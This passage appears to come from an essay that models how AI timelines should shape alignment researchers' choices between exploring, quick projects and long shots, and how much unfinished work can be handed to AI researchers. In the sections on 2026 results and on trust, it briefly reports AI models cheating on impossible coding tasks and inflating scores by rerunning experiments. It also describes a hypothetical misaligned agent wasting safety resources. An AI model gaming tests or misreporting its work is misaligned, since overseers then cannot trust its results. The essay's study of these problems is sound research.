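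|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6.2 years | 96% | 80% |
| 10 years | 4.2 years | 88% | 59% |
| 3 years | 2.3 years | 68% | 28% |
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 42% | 7% |

The researcher who is two years into exploring should continue for about four more months if the median timeline is three years, and for another two years and two months if it is ten years. If the median is one year, the time to switch to implementation was eleven months ago.

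Wentworth's claim therefore holds for a known date but less well for an unknown one. With a median timeline of 100 years, the best plan is to explore for 8.6 years, about twice as long as with a median of 10. A researcher who follows the 100-year plan when the median is 10 years has a 49% chance of success instead of 59%. Both plans begin with at least four years of exploring, so someone starting today can wait that long before choosing between them.

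Wentworth's defence is that timelines matter only if there is a real chance of AI arriving within about 18 months, and that in 2022 most forecasters were very confident that it would not. A constant hazard with a ten-year median gives a 10% chance of arrival in that period, so it does not match those forecasters' views. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply to Wentworth, accepts most of his premises but adds about a 5% chance that an unexpected breakthrough produces runaway AI within five years. It therefore values mentoring and approaches that need many years of sequential work less, and recommends building a secure environment for testing dangerous models soon. By itself, though, a 5% risk reduces the value of a result five years away by only 5%. The risk matters more as a reason to have some protection ready early.

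The formula for x also assumes that the researcher can't recognise a good idea before implementing it. If a good idea is obvious on sight and there is nothing else worth implementing, the researcher should explore until one turns up, whatever the timeline. Real ideas probably fall between these two cases, because tests reveal some of their faults before implementation and others appear in use.

### Implementing the current idea first

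The commenter sudo asked Wentworth why reducing the 18-month gap shouldn't be a priority if timelines are short. One way to reduce it is to put the best current idea into commercial models now, which sudo thought worthwhile mainly if timelines are short.

The same model can test that claim. Suppose a good idea is recognisable and worth 1, while the current best idea is worth v, a fraction of that. Each takes L years to implement, and only the best method in use when AI arrives counts. The chance that a good idea turns up before AI does is r = a/(a + h), and the chance that an implementation finishes before AI arrives is q = e^(−hL). Exploring until a good idea turns up and then implementing it is worth rq. Implementing the current idea first and exploring afterwards is worth

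q × (v + (1 − v)rq),

because the current idea provides v once it is in place, and a good idea adds the rest if it also arrives in time. The second plan is better if v exceeds r(1 − q)/(1 − rq).

With a = 0.5 and an 18-month lead time, this threshold is 0.42 for medians of thirty and ten years, 0.39 for three years and 0.32 for one year. The threshold changes little, so sudo overstates the contrast between long and short timelines. If the current idea is worth half as much as a good one, the researcher should implement it first at all four medians, and if it is worth a quarter, at none of them. Wentworth is right that the timeline hardly matters to the choice, but researchers shouldn't delay a fairly good idea until AI is 18 months away, because they can wait without risk only if they know the date.

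This calculation omits one reason to wait, which is that a safeguard built for today's models may not work on the systems that eventually become dangerous. In that case, v is low however well the safeguard works now.

### What the date says about the options

Daniel Paleka objected that the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble current ones if they arrive early, and his objection also applies here. In best-arm terms, the date affects the value of the options as well as the number of trials. Wentworth replied that the causation runs from the design to the date. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, answered that if humanity lost the ability to make computer chips, timelines would lengthen for reasons unrelated to AI design, and researchers would then have time to invent designs that could overtake current ones. Evidence about the date can therefore be evidence about the design. Wentworth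 said he would probably accept a narrower claim, that the time current designs need to reach AGI helps determine whether another design gets there first.

sudo's other objection is that some ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. The best-arm model ignores this because every option gives useful information from its first trial. The long shot described earlier, with five stages of about a year each, gives nothing until the last stage is complete. If AI arrives in exactly three years and implementation takes 18 months, the chance of completing all five stages in time is 2%. If it arrives in ten years, the chance is 93%, and with 100 years it is practically certain. So Wentworth is nearly right that 10 and 100 years call for the same research, but the difference between three and ten years is decisive for a project like this.

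He replied that this was a central point of disagreement. He expects good foundational work to produce useful results along the way by removing shared obstacles, which he calls "convergent subproblems". His example is his own research on abstraction, which asks which summaries of the world any capable mind would use. It grew out of theoretical questions about agents, but he thinks it may also help with interpretability tools. If work removes no shared obstacle, he doubts that it is on the right track.

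Wentworth's own programme provides some evidence about whether such work brings benefits along the way. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes several years of work on "natural latents", a mathematical account of which information about a system remains useful at a distance. The results it lists are mostly theorems and mathematical conditions, and it calls the search for the next step wide open. One commenter objected that natural latents did not look like much progress towards understanding human concepts or directing AI systems. This doesn't show that the work has failed, but its nearer benefits are still mostly hoped for.

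### The rule at the end of 2026

In 2022 Wentworth could treat the 18-month window as a remote case. By November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, defined as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Other forecasters expect it later. Under a constant hazard, the median time to arrival is about 22 months at the lower probability and 9 months at the higher, and the best total time to explore is 1.7 or 0.9 years, respectively. An 18-month implementation that starts at once has a 57% chance of finishing in time at the lower probability and a 25% chance at the higher.

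The forecasts also changed too quickly to serve as a known date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would exist before 2029. A researcher who treated the end of 2028 as the date and needed an 18-month lead time would have planned to switch to implementation in mid-2027, ten months later. By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all thought that such AI would probably arrive in 2027, so the researcher should have switched by mid-2026 at the latest and was already at least four months late.

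AI may also be shortening the lead time. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Wentworth agreed in 2022 that faster implementation would shorten the window in which timelines matter. If the lead time is now six months, an implementation started now has a 63–83% chance of finishing in time on the November forecasts. A researcher who trusts a fixed date can explore for a year longer. But if the date is unknown, the shorter lead time strengthens the case for implementing a current idea first, because the threshold for doing so falls to about 0.2 at all four medians.

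Faster coding shortens only part of the process, because a company must still test a safeguard, decide that it is worth any loss of performance, and perhaps train a model with it. Wentworth's estimate includes only basic tests, so it may be too short for a method that has to work reliably on systems more capable than any before them.

Wentworth has not switched to implementation. According to the 2025 update, he and his collaborator plan to stay with foundational questions "until very late in the game", even if timelines are short. They expect to hand some of the work to AI systems, but think that human understanding will remain the main limit, since someone has to distinguish real progress from plausible nonsense. In an exchange under Vladimir_Nesov's post, Wentworth had already advised researchers to learn to use AI researchers productively themselves. The plan to stay with foundational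 questions for so long goes beyond the 18-month rule, under which anyone who accepts the November forecasts should already start implementing.

When implementation must begin, the rule calls for implementing the best idea available to the field, which may be someone else's. A researcher two years into an unfinished project therefore may not need to rush it into use.

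## The view that unfinished research can be handed to AI systems

The stopping models above give an unfinished project no value once transformative AI arrives. In April 2025, Vladimir_Nesov argued that this is a mistake. People will have to tell the first AI systems capable of research what to work on, and can direct them only towards ideas that somebody has described clearly enough. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as such a description. Without it, people would rely more on the AI's judgement about which questions deserve attention.

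This claim is stronger than the familiar advice to keep some long projects going in case timelines are long. It applies even if AIs that can do research are certain to arrive within months, and it covers work that people alone would need decades to make practical. Nesov's main examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. The argument matters less for interpretability and AI control, which may become useful before such AIs arrive.

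If Nesov is right, an unfinished project is worth more than one never begun, so one of Mintz-Woo's two conditions for treating a hazard rate as a discount rate is not met.

### What a handoff adds to the long shot

The handoff value, φ, is the value of an unfinished project when AI systems able to continue it arrive, divided by the value of the same progress in a finished project. If three of the five stages of the long shot, worth 3 when finished, are complete, the project is worth 1.8 when φ = 1 and 0.18 when φ = 0.1.

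Take a constant hazard with a one-year median. The chance of getting through one stage before AI arrives is q = 0.591, and the chance of getting through all five is q^5 = 0.072. The chance that AI arrives after exactly k stages is q^k(1 − q), and the researcher has then done k/5 of the work. Multiplying these two and adding up the results for k from 0 to 4 gives 0.196, which is the expected share of the work done on runs that AI's arrival cuts short. The long shot is therefore worth

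3 × (0.072 + 0.196φ).

At full handoff value, the long shot comes to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for one quick project, which has a single stage and so leaves nothing to hand over if interrupted. At a tenth of full handoff value, the long shot comes to 0.27, which is less than the quick project. The two are equal when φ is about 0.64. With a median above about 2.2 years, the long shot comes to more than the quick project even without any handoff value.

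With handoff value, the long shot can also be worth fewer quick results and still match a run of quick projects. The "No handoff value" column gives the earlier figures for comparison.

| Median arrival | No handoff value | A tenth | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 years | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 7.9 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 18.6 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 5.0 |

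The last column assumes full handoff value, so each completed stage earns a fifth of the long shot's worth even if the researcher never reaches the end. AI's arrival then cuts off both kinds of work in the same way, and short timelines don't reduce the value of long-horizon research relative to quick work. The long shot would still have to be worth five quick results to match quick work, and in this example it is worth only three.

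Even a small handoff value greatly reduces the penalty for very long projects. For the twenty-stage project that roughly matched Segerie's factor of ten, a handoff value of 0.1 cuts the penalty from 11 to about 5.

A high handoff value also weakens the case for finishing. Suppose one stage remains and the median is one year. With no handoff value, the agenda's whole value depends on finishing that stage, and continuing is worth 3 × 0.591 = 1.77. With full handoff value, the four completed stages keep their worth even if the researcher leaves, so continuing adds only 0.35 and a quick project is the better choice. Switching is better if the handoff value is above about 0.83. A researcher who trusts AI to take over the work may have a good reason to start a long agenda, but has little reason to complete it personally.

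### Saved work and direction

The size of φ depends on what AI researchers would do without the human work. AI becomes able to do research at one date, and results no longer count after a later date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI researchers arrive when two of the five stages are complete, and that the window between the two dates lasts six months on average, with a constant hazard of closing. If AI works s times as fast as a person, it completes stages at a rate of s a year while the window closes at a rate of 2 a year, so it finishes m remaining stages in time with probability (s/(s + 2))^m.

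| Speed of AI relative to a person | Chance of finishing from scratch | Chance of finishing after two human stages | φ if AI would pursue the agenda anyway | φ if AI would otherwise ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 0.4% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 40% | 58% | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| 100 times | 91% | 94% | 0.09 | 2.36 |

The last two columns divide the gain in the chance of success by two fifths, the share of the work that people did. If AI would pursue the agenda anyway, the human work only saves time. The time saved is worth little if AI is too slow to finish, or so fast that it could redo two years of human work in a week. A commenter, Knight Lee, raised the second possibility, asking whether some ideas would need so much superintelligence to complete that the human head start would hardly matter.

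If AI would otherwise ignore the agenda, it attempts the agenda only because of the human work. The value of that work keeps rising with speed and can exceed full handoff value, because two stages of human work lead to all five. Nesov's argument is mainly about this kind of value.

This difference is enough to decide between the two projects. Suppose AI researchers will work at ten times human speed and the median is one year. If they would pursue the agenda anyway, choosing the long shot gains 0.40, less than the 0.59 from a quick project. If they would otherwise ignore it, the long shot gains 1.11, assuming that somebody will run the agenda and that people can recognise a good result. The long shot stays ahead of the quick project if the chance that both assumptions hold is above 42%, or above 26% if AI researchers work at a hundred times human speed.

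These comparisons treat the quick project as a safeguard that has to be in place when AI systems that can do research arrive. If those systems could build it just as well, the quick project loses most of its value too, falling to 0.10 if they work at ten times human speed. A researcher with short timelines should therefore ask whether AI would soon do each project anyway.

In this model, only the product of AI's speed and the average length of the window matters. AI working at human speed in a five-year window does as well as AI working ten times faster in six months. Davidmanheim, who supported Nesov's post, pointed out that superintelligence could take a long time even if an early form of AGI arrives soon, which would make the window long. Some human work also saves time no matter how fast AI becomes. Another commenter, avturchin, gave the example of research on ageing, because much of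 it consists of collecting data on very slow processes over many years.

### Who will put AI to work on the agenda

Nikola Jurkovic accepted Nesov's goal but argued that reaching it depends on the leaders of AI companies. AI agents will pursue an agenda only if those leaders choose it, or if the agents choose it and the leaders defer to them. Work on an agenda the leaders don't respect will probably be wasted, so Jurkovic advised researchers to concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Jurkovic also expects a period when agents are good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies want human experts to supervise them. People without recognisable credentials or good relations with the companies are less likely to get those jobs.

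Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter. He argued that no company keeps a large lead for long, and that if even one of the leading companies sells access to its models, outside researchers can use them for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control most of the computing power and will keep more of it for themselves once AI can do research. Outsiders' alignment research might then go faster than it does today and still fall further behind the development of dangerous systems. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research much.

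Thane Ruthenis thought that public access to the most capable models might end. Beyond some level of capability, a model may be too useful for cyberattacks to sell openly, or more profitable to keep in-house. Companies might sell it only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerates, a public model just three months behind the best private one could be much weaker. Ruthenis would like a trusted organisation to arrange early access for alignment researchers.

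Events so far have given each of them some support. In November 2026, three computer scientists used a publicly available model to solve a famous problem about networks, much as Wentworth expected. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. This restriction is close to what Ruthenis feared. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the independent evaluator METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a public model three months behind the private one lacks progress that used to take six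 months.

Jurkovic's point about leadership also looks stronger inside the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still set the higher-level directions, and in one recent project this was the only meaningful role left for a human. For now, a well-described agenda can guide a very large workforce of agents if the right people choose it. That may not last, since the companies expect agents to develop their successors without human direction by 2027 or 2028.

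Some alignment experiments are still cheap enough for many small organisations to afford, despite Teixeira's worry about computing power. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

### Waiting for better tools

If AI will soon do some kinds of research much faster, researchers may do better to postpone that work. Jurkovic suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort relative to the rest of research. Daniel Paleka made the same case at length in 2025. He compared research to the "wait calculation" in space travel, in which a probe launched in 2040 can reach a star before one launched in 2025 because it has a much better engine. He wrote that many projects should stay as written plans until AI can implement them.

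Paleka reviewed his own papers from 2024 and judged about half of them mistimed. One of them required him and his colleagues to build a platform for a competition in attacking and defending language models. Its results depended heavily on models that were soon outdated, and he thought the same paper would take much less work in 2026. He suggested assuming that coding time halves every year, and asking why each project must be done now rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

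Under this assumption, a project that needs five years of coding with today's tools would take 5 × 2^(−w) years if the researcher waited w years and then used the tools available at that point throughout. Waiting 1.8 years would give the earliest finish, 3.2 years from now. But unlike a probe, which can't change its engine on the way, a researcher can change tools partway through. Someone who starts today and always uses the latest tools would finish after 2.2 years, a year earlier than by waiting.

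Waiting therefore doesn't make a coding project finish sooner. It saves the researcher's time, which is valuable if they have other work that AI tools don't speed up. Suppose a result needs a year of thinking and a year's worth of coding at today's speed. It takes 1.76 years if the coding is done first and 1.43 if the thinking is. If the median time until AI arrives is one year, doing the thinking first raises the chance of finishing before then from 30% to 37%. If the thinking and the coding belong to two separate projects of equal worth, the order makes almost no difference at that median, because the coding project would deliver its result sooner if it came first.

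Paleka made exceptions for security flaws that others might exploit, for work that removes an obstacle for other researchers, and for projects that teach lasting skills. He also made an exception for work that introduces a new agenda or informs policy, because ideas take time to spread. The exception for new agendas fits with Nesov's argument, since both are reasons to write down a research direction now and leave much of its implementation for later.

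Steven Byrnes's *“Endgame safety” for AGI* argues against taking this view further and leaving most safety work to the end. Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean the work that remains when people are already handling AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some work can only happen then, such as checking the final code for bugs, and researchers will also know more about how AGI works by then. But they will be very short of time, because someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first, and ten times as many people can't do everything ten times as fast.

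Clearing up confused concepts may take years of calendar time, and persuading a field to accept the results may take even longer. Training new researchers is slow too. Byrnes also points out that early results can influence which kind of AI gets built. A researcher who learns at the last minute that the whole design is unsafe will have no time to start again. Even when researchers find a fault, a hurried fix might only make a deceptive system better at avoiding detection.

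AI systems that can do research weaken some of these points, because they don't need years of training and a company can run thousands of copies of them. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an earlier endgame might even help if it meant that more of the automated research went into safety. But AI doesn't obviously make people agree sooner about counterintuitive ideas, and it can't influence design decisions made before it could do the research. Human work that settles concepts or changes what companies build is therefore worth doing before these systems arrive, however cheap code becomes.

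### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

When Nesov wrote, there was little evidence about what research AI could continue. By the end of 2026 there was striking evidence on both sides, beginning with mathematics. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture of theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two numbers computed from a square grid of entries, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that no such power is enough for the permanent. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

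On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the network result, a fast method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and it makes no random choices. Previous methods had only one of these properties. The three wrote that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and that they verified the result, then simplified and clarified it. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent roughly two years on this problem.

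These results show that AI can finish work on which people have been stuck for decades, but they offer less support for handing over partial progress. Neither AI proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the long-running programme that Ketan Mulmuley founded to prove a direct consequence of VP ≠ VNP about permanents and determinants. Similarly, in October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found that the AI had invented a construction completely unlike those people had been using.

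Earlier work may have helped in less visible ways, since the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture cites a great deal of it. But the clearest thing people handed over was the question, an exact statement of what to prove and an explanation of why it mattered, sometimes written decades earlier. For VP ≠ VNP, handing over the conjecture was enormously valuable, but the programme built to attack it seems to have helped little.

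AI did much worse when it had to decide what counted as progress. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables has changed. Each run used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

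The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. But within ten hours they dropped their most ambitious aims after small, weak tests, and they never fundamentally changed their approach. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. They stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, although it used its whole budget. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work, but the scores fell well short of the standard.

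In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a task with a numerical score. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that it had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models inflated their scores by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better result.

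Another part of this test bears directly on handoff value. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data and remembered its details. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and it fell short as well. If a finished method isn't always enough for AI to reproduce a result, a half-finished agenda may well not be either. (These models are older than the 6.2 Astra of November, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast.)

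AI systems have also had successes in alignment research. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production.

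*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reported broader success. Its agents worked on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods reduced each fault significantly, and the improvement carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They could also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but each person had at most eight hours to propose one idea, while the agents could keep improving theirs against a score.

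### Which kind of task an alignment agenda resembles

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, and the distinction fits these results well. A crisp task, such as writing a proof that a program can check, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has no such standard, and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. For some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. AI has done best on crisp tasks, including some that people had failed to solve for decades. On the two open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, it could do the crisp parts but not the fuzzy ones.

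An alignment agenda usually contains both exact problems and fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Wentworth's work on natural latents has produced theorems, and researchers could give AI an exact conjecture in that area today with a good chance of success. But someone has to decide whether the theorem describes anything in real AI systems, and whether it would make a dangerous system safer. Bowkis and colleagues think such questions are more common in alignment than in research that makes AI more capable, where researchers can measure performance directly. It isn't safe to test whether a powerful AI is aligned by letting it act freely, so researchers use indirect tests and must judge what the results imply. Choosing between research directions is another fuzzy task.

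Handing over the fuzzy part also requires more trust. Kajus noted that Nesov's argument depends on people being able to trust that the future AI researcher really wants to help. Another commenter, Haiku, expected that it wouldn't. If the system has other aims, careful human direction gives little protection. Pistillo and colleagues describe a possible case in which a misaligned agent with authority over research approves safety experiments that merely waste resources.

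Even an AI without hidden aims could mislead people. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, and that many copies of the same model will tend to make the same ones. Scientists normally correct such mistakes through further work, but a company relying on flawed alignment research might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

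Segerie warned that the agenda may also be wrong. He suggested giving future AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. A fast workforce increases the risk from a wrong agenda, since it could spend all the available time on the wrong question. Learning that a mathematical conjecture is false can still be useful. The danger is greatest when nobody can tell whether the agenda has failed.

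On this view, a researcher who is two years into a long shot and whose median AI timeline is one year has more reason to make the vague parts of the project precise than to complete another stage. A vague hope that some idea will help with alignment could become an exact conjecture, or a test that a bad method would fail. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments. It considers automated research already practical where outcomes can be graded, and thinks that designing good evaluations is replacing coming up with ideas as the main difficulty.

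A researcher's notes on what went wrong may be as useful as the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested came up with reasonable first ideas by themselves, so a researcher adds little by supplying more. They had trouble judging whether a failed experiment had really ruled an idea out and deciding what to try next. Someone who has worked on the question for two years may know both, but much of that knowledge will be lost unless they write it down before moving on.

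## The view that long shots are right if known approaches will fail

Every comparison so far has given the known approach some value. In June 2022 a LessWrong writer called harsimony considered what follows if it has none, in a short post titled *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*. The post imagines a researcher who is convinced of two things:

1. AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe soon, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.
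2. No approach available soon can make that less likely.

A researcher who expects known approaches to fail should work on bigger projects that take longer to pay off, even though AI will probably cut them short. This researcher assumes near-term work is useless, so any chance of finishing something useful is better. harsimony concludes that foundational research, recruitment and building up the field are worthwhile even for a pessimist.

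The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise. The first makes the conclusion surprising, but harsimony says that the conclusion doesn't depend on the timeline or the size of the risk. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the long project has some chance of being finished in time and of helping if it is.

harsimony doesn't actually believe that near-term work is useless, and recommends funding a mixture of projects because some may succeed soon. A commenter went further and doubted that anyone could be confident of the second premise. People hadn't tried many near-term approaches and seen them fail, the commenter wrote. They had hardly tried any.

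### Comparing the two gains

Suppose a researcher can raise the chance of a good outcome by *a* with more work on known approaches, or by *f* with work on the long shot. Both figures already account for the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished. The researcher should choose the long shot when *f* is greater than *a*.

The overall level of risk doesn't appear in this comparison. harsimony makes the same point elsewhere, arguing that what matters is how much a project can change the probability of doom. Cutting that probability from 99% to 90% and cutting it from 10% to 1% both improve the chance of survival by nine percentage points. (harsimony says that each makes the future ten times more valuable in expectation, but that is true only of the first, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%.)

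Suppose the five-stage long shot would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if finished in time, and the one-stage quick project would raise it by 2. The chances of finishing under a constant hazard are the same as before.

| Median arrival | Long shot (f) | Known approach, if it works (a) | Known approach, if it is useless (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 8.9 points | 2.0 points | 0 |
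| 10 years | 7.2 points | 1.9 points | 0 |
| 3 years | 3.5 points | 1.6 points | 0 |
| 1 year | 0.7 points | 1.2 points | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.01 points | 0.5 points | 0 |

If the known approach is useless, the long shot is the better choice in every row. Discounting makes f smaller but can't make it negative, so the discount rate doesn't affect the choice. If the known approach is worth even 2 points, the rate does matter, and the researcher should switch to the known approach when the median is below about 1.4 years.

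A researcher can be in the second situation without believing that known approaches work. Someone who is 80% sure that the quick project is useless, but thinks it would otherwise be worth 10 points, should value it at 2 points. The timeline can therefore still matter to a researcher who strongly doubts known approaches.

If the researcher can keep producing quick results and their benefits add up, known approaches are the better choice even when each result is worth less. Each one then has to be worth more than about 0.5 points with a one-year median, and more than 1.3 points with a three-year median.

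Progress already made favours continuing. With a one-year median and a single quick project worth 2 points, the researcher two years into the long shot should finish it if at least one of the five stages is done, though the advantage is tiny if only one is.

A hard deadline can reduce f to zero. If each stage takes at least six months and AI will certainly arrive in two years, nobody can finish the long shot. If a is also zero, the comparison gives no reason to prefer either project, and the case for the long shot depends on what AI systems could do with the unfinished work.

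### When only reaching the target counts

Known approaches can also be useless even if they make real progress. If a good outcome requires a certain level of safety and anything less is a catastrophe, progress that stops short of that level doesn't help.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambling problem with this structure. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains it through a game in which a gambler bets at even stakes until she reaches a target or loses everything. Under "timid play" she bets $1 each time. Under "bold play" she bets all she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

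Suppose she has $25, needs $100, and wins each bet with probability 0.49. Every bet loses money on average, so not betting maximises her expected fortune but gives her no chance of reaching $100. With bold play she needs to win twice in a row, first to reach $50 and then $100, which has probability 0.49², or 24%. With timid play, Siegrist's formula gives her a chance of only 3%, because over many small bets her results tend towards the average, which is a loss. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance than bold play.

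A small change in the odds reverses this. If she wins each bet with probability 0.51, timid play succeeds 64% of the time and bold play only 26%. (The timid gambler needs about 1,970 bets on average, so she needs plenty of time.) A distant target therefore justifies gambling only if there is no reliable way to reach it in small steps.

Biologists apply similar reasoning to animals that must eat enough during the day to survive the night. Under the daily energy budget rule, as Bateson (1997) states it, an animal choosing between two food sources with the same average yield should prefer the steadier one if the steadier one provides enough food, and the more variable one otherwise. An animal that is certain to starve on the steady source is no worse off if the variable one yields even less.

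In a research example with invented numbers, a good outcome requires 10 points of safety and the field has none. There is time for either four known projects, worth 1 point each, or one long shot with a 5% chance of providing all 10 points and otherwise none. The known projects provide more on average (4 points, compared with 0.5), but they cannot reach the target, so the long shot is the right choice. If the field already had 7 points, the known projects would be the right choice, because they would be certain to reach the target and the long shot would still have only a 5% chance.

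This contradicts the assumption, used in the bandit models and the break-even table, that the values of separate results add up. A known result makes the difference between failure and success if it takes the field from 9 points to 10, but it is worth nothing if the field ends up with 4. Its value depends on what everyone else achieves, so a researcher can't work it out from the project alone.

The researcher would also have to know where the target is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20 points. Four points from known projects then give a 20% chance of reaching it, while the long shot gives 2.5%. This is the same eight-to-one ratio as for the average number of points. When the target is uncertain, each additional point raises the chance of success, even if the outcome itself is all or nothing. The case for gambling therefore requires confidence that known approaches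 can't reach the target.

Someone with that confidence might also try to gain time. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which long worked on the theory of alignment, reached this position. By his account, MIRI thinks doom is about 99% likely and wants to stop AGI research entirely. It expects this to fail too, but considers it the least hopeless option. Herd compares the strategy to "playing to the outs", a card player's term for playing as if the few cards that could still win will turn up.

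A delay that moved the median from one year to two would triple the long shot's value, by raising the chance of completing all five stages from 7% to 23%. A researcher who believes that only long shots can work therefore also has a strong reason to favour delay.

### The case that known approaches may be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that effort can reduce the risk by degrees. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks that large investments in safety and political will for international coordination could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%. If he is right, a is well above zero for at least some known approaches. His view is compatible with an all-or-nothing outcome, since more effort raises the chance of success when nobody knows how much is needed.

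Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a different argument for known approaches in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, but argues that people don't have to do that directly. They need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it well. Human researchers will still be able to understand the AI's work, because it is in their own field. If people could eventually have aligned a superintelligence, Leike argues, this AI can too.

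If this argument is right, the target is much closer than it looks, because known methods only have to work on the first AI systems that can take over alignment research. It is open to the same doubts about trust and judgement as any other plan to hand research to AI.

The disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In an easy world, the methods that companies already use are enough, so neither project changes the outcome. In a middling world, more work on known approaches changes the outcome. In a hard world, only the long shot can help. Suppose each project would achieve the same gain in the world where it helps. With a median timeline of one year, the long shot is then the better choice only if the hard world is at least 8.2 times as likely as the middling one. The required ratio falls to 2.3 with a median of three years and 1.1 with thirty.

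A researcher who gives the middling world 15% and the hard world 60% should therefore choose the known approach if the median is one year and the long shot if it is three years. A researcher who thinks the two worlds are equally likely should choose the known approach at all of these medians. The probability of the easy world does not affect the choice, so two people can disagree greatly about the overall danger and still choose the same project.

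*gearing up for long timelines in a hard world* describes a pessimist making this choice. Its author decides to prepare for a world where alignment is hard and timelines are long, partly because they believe AI systems' capabilities carry over to new situations better than their alignment does. The author also cites personal fit, which is a sensible reason because someone who is much better at theory than engineering has a higher f and a lower a than the average researcher.

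### How well known methods work

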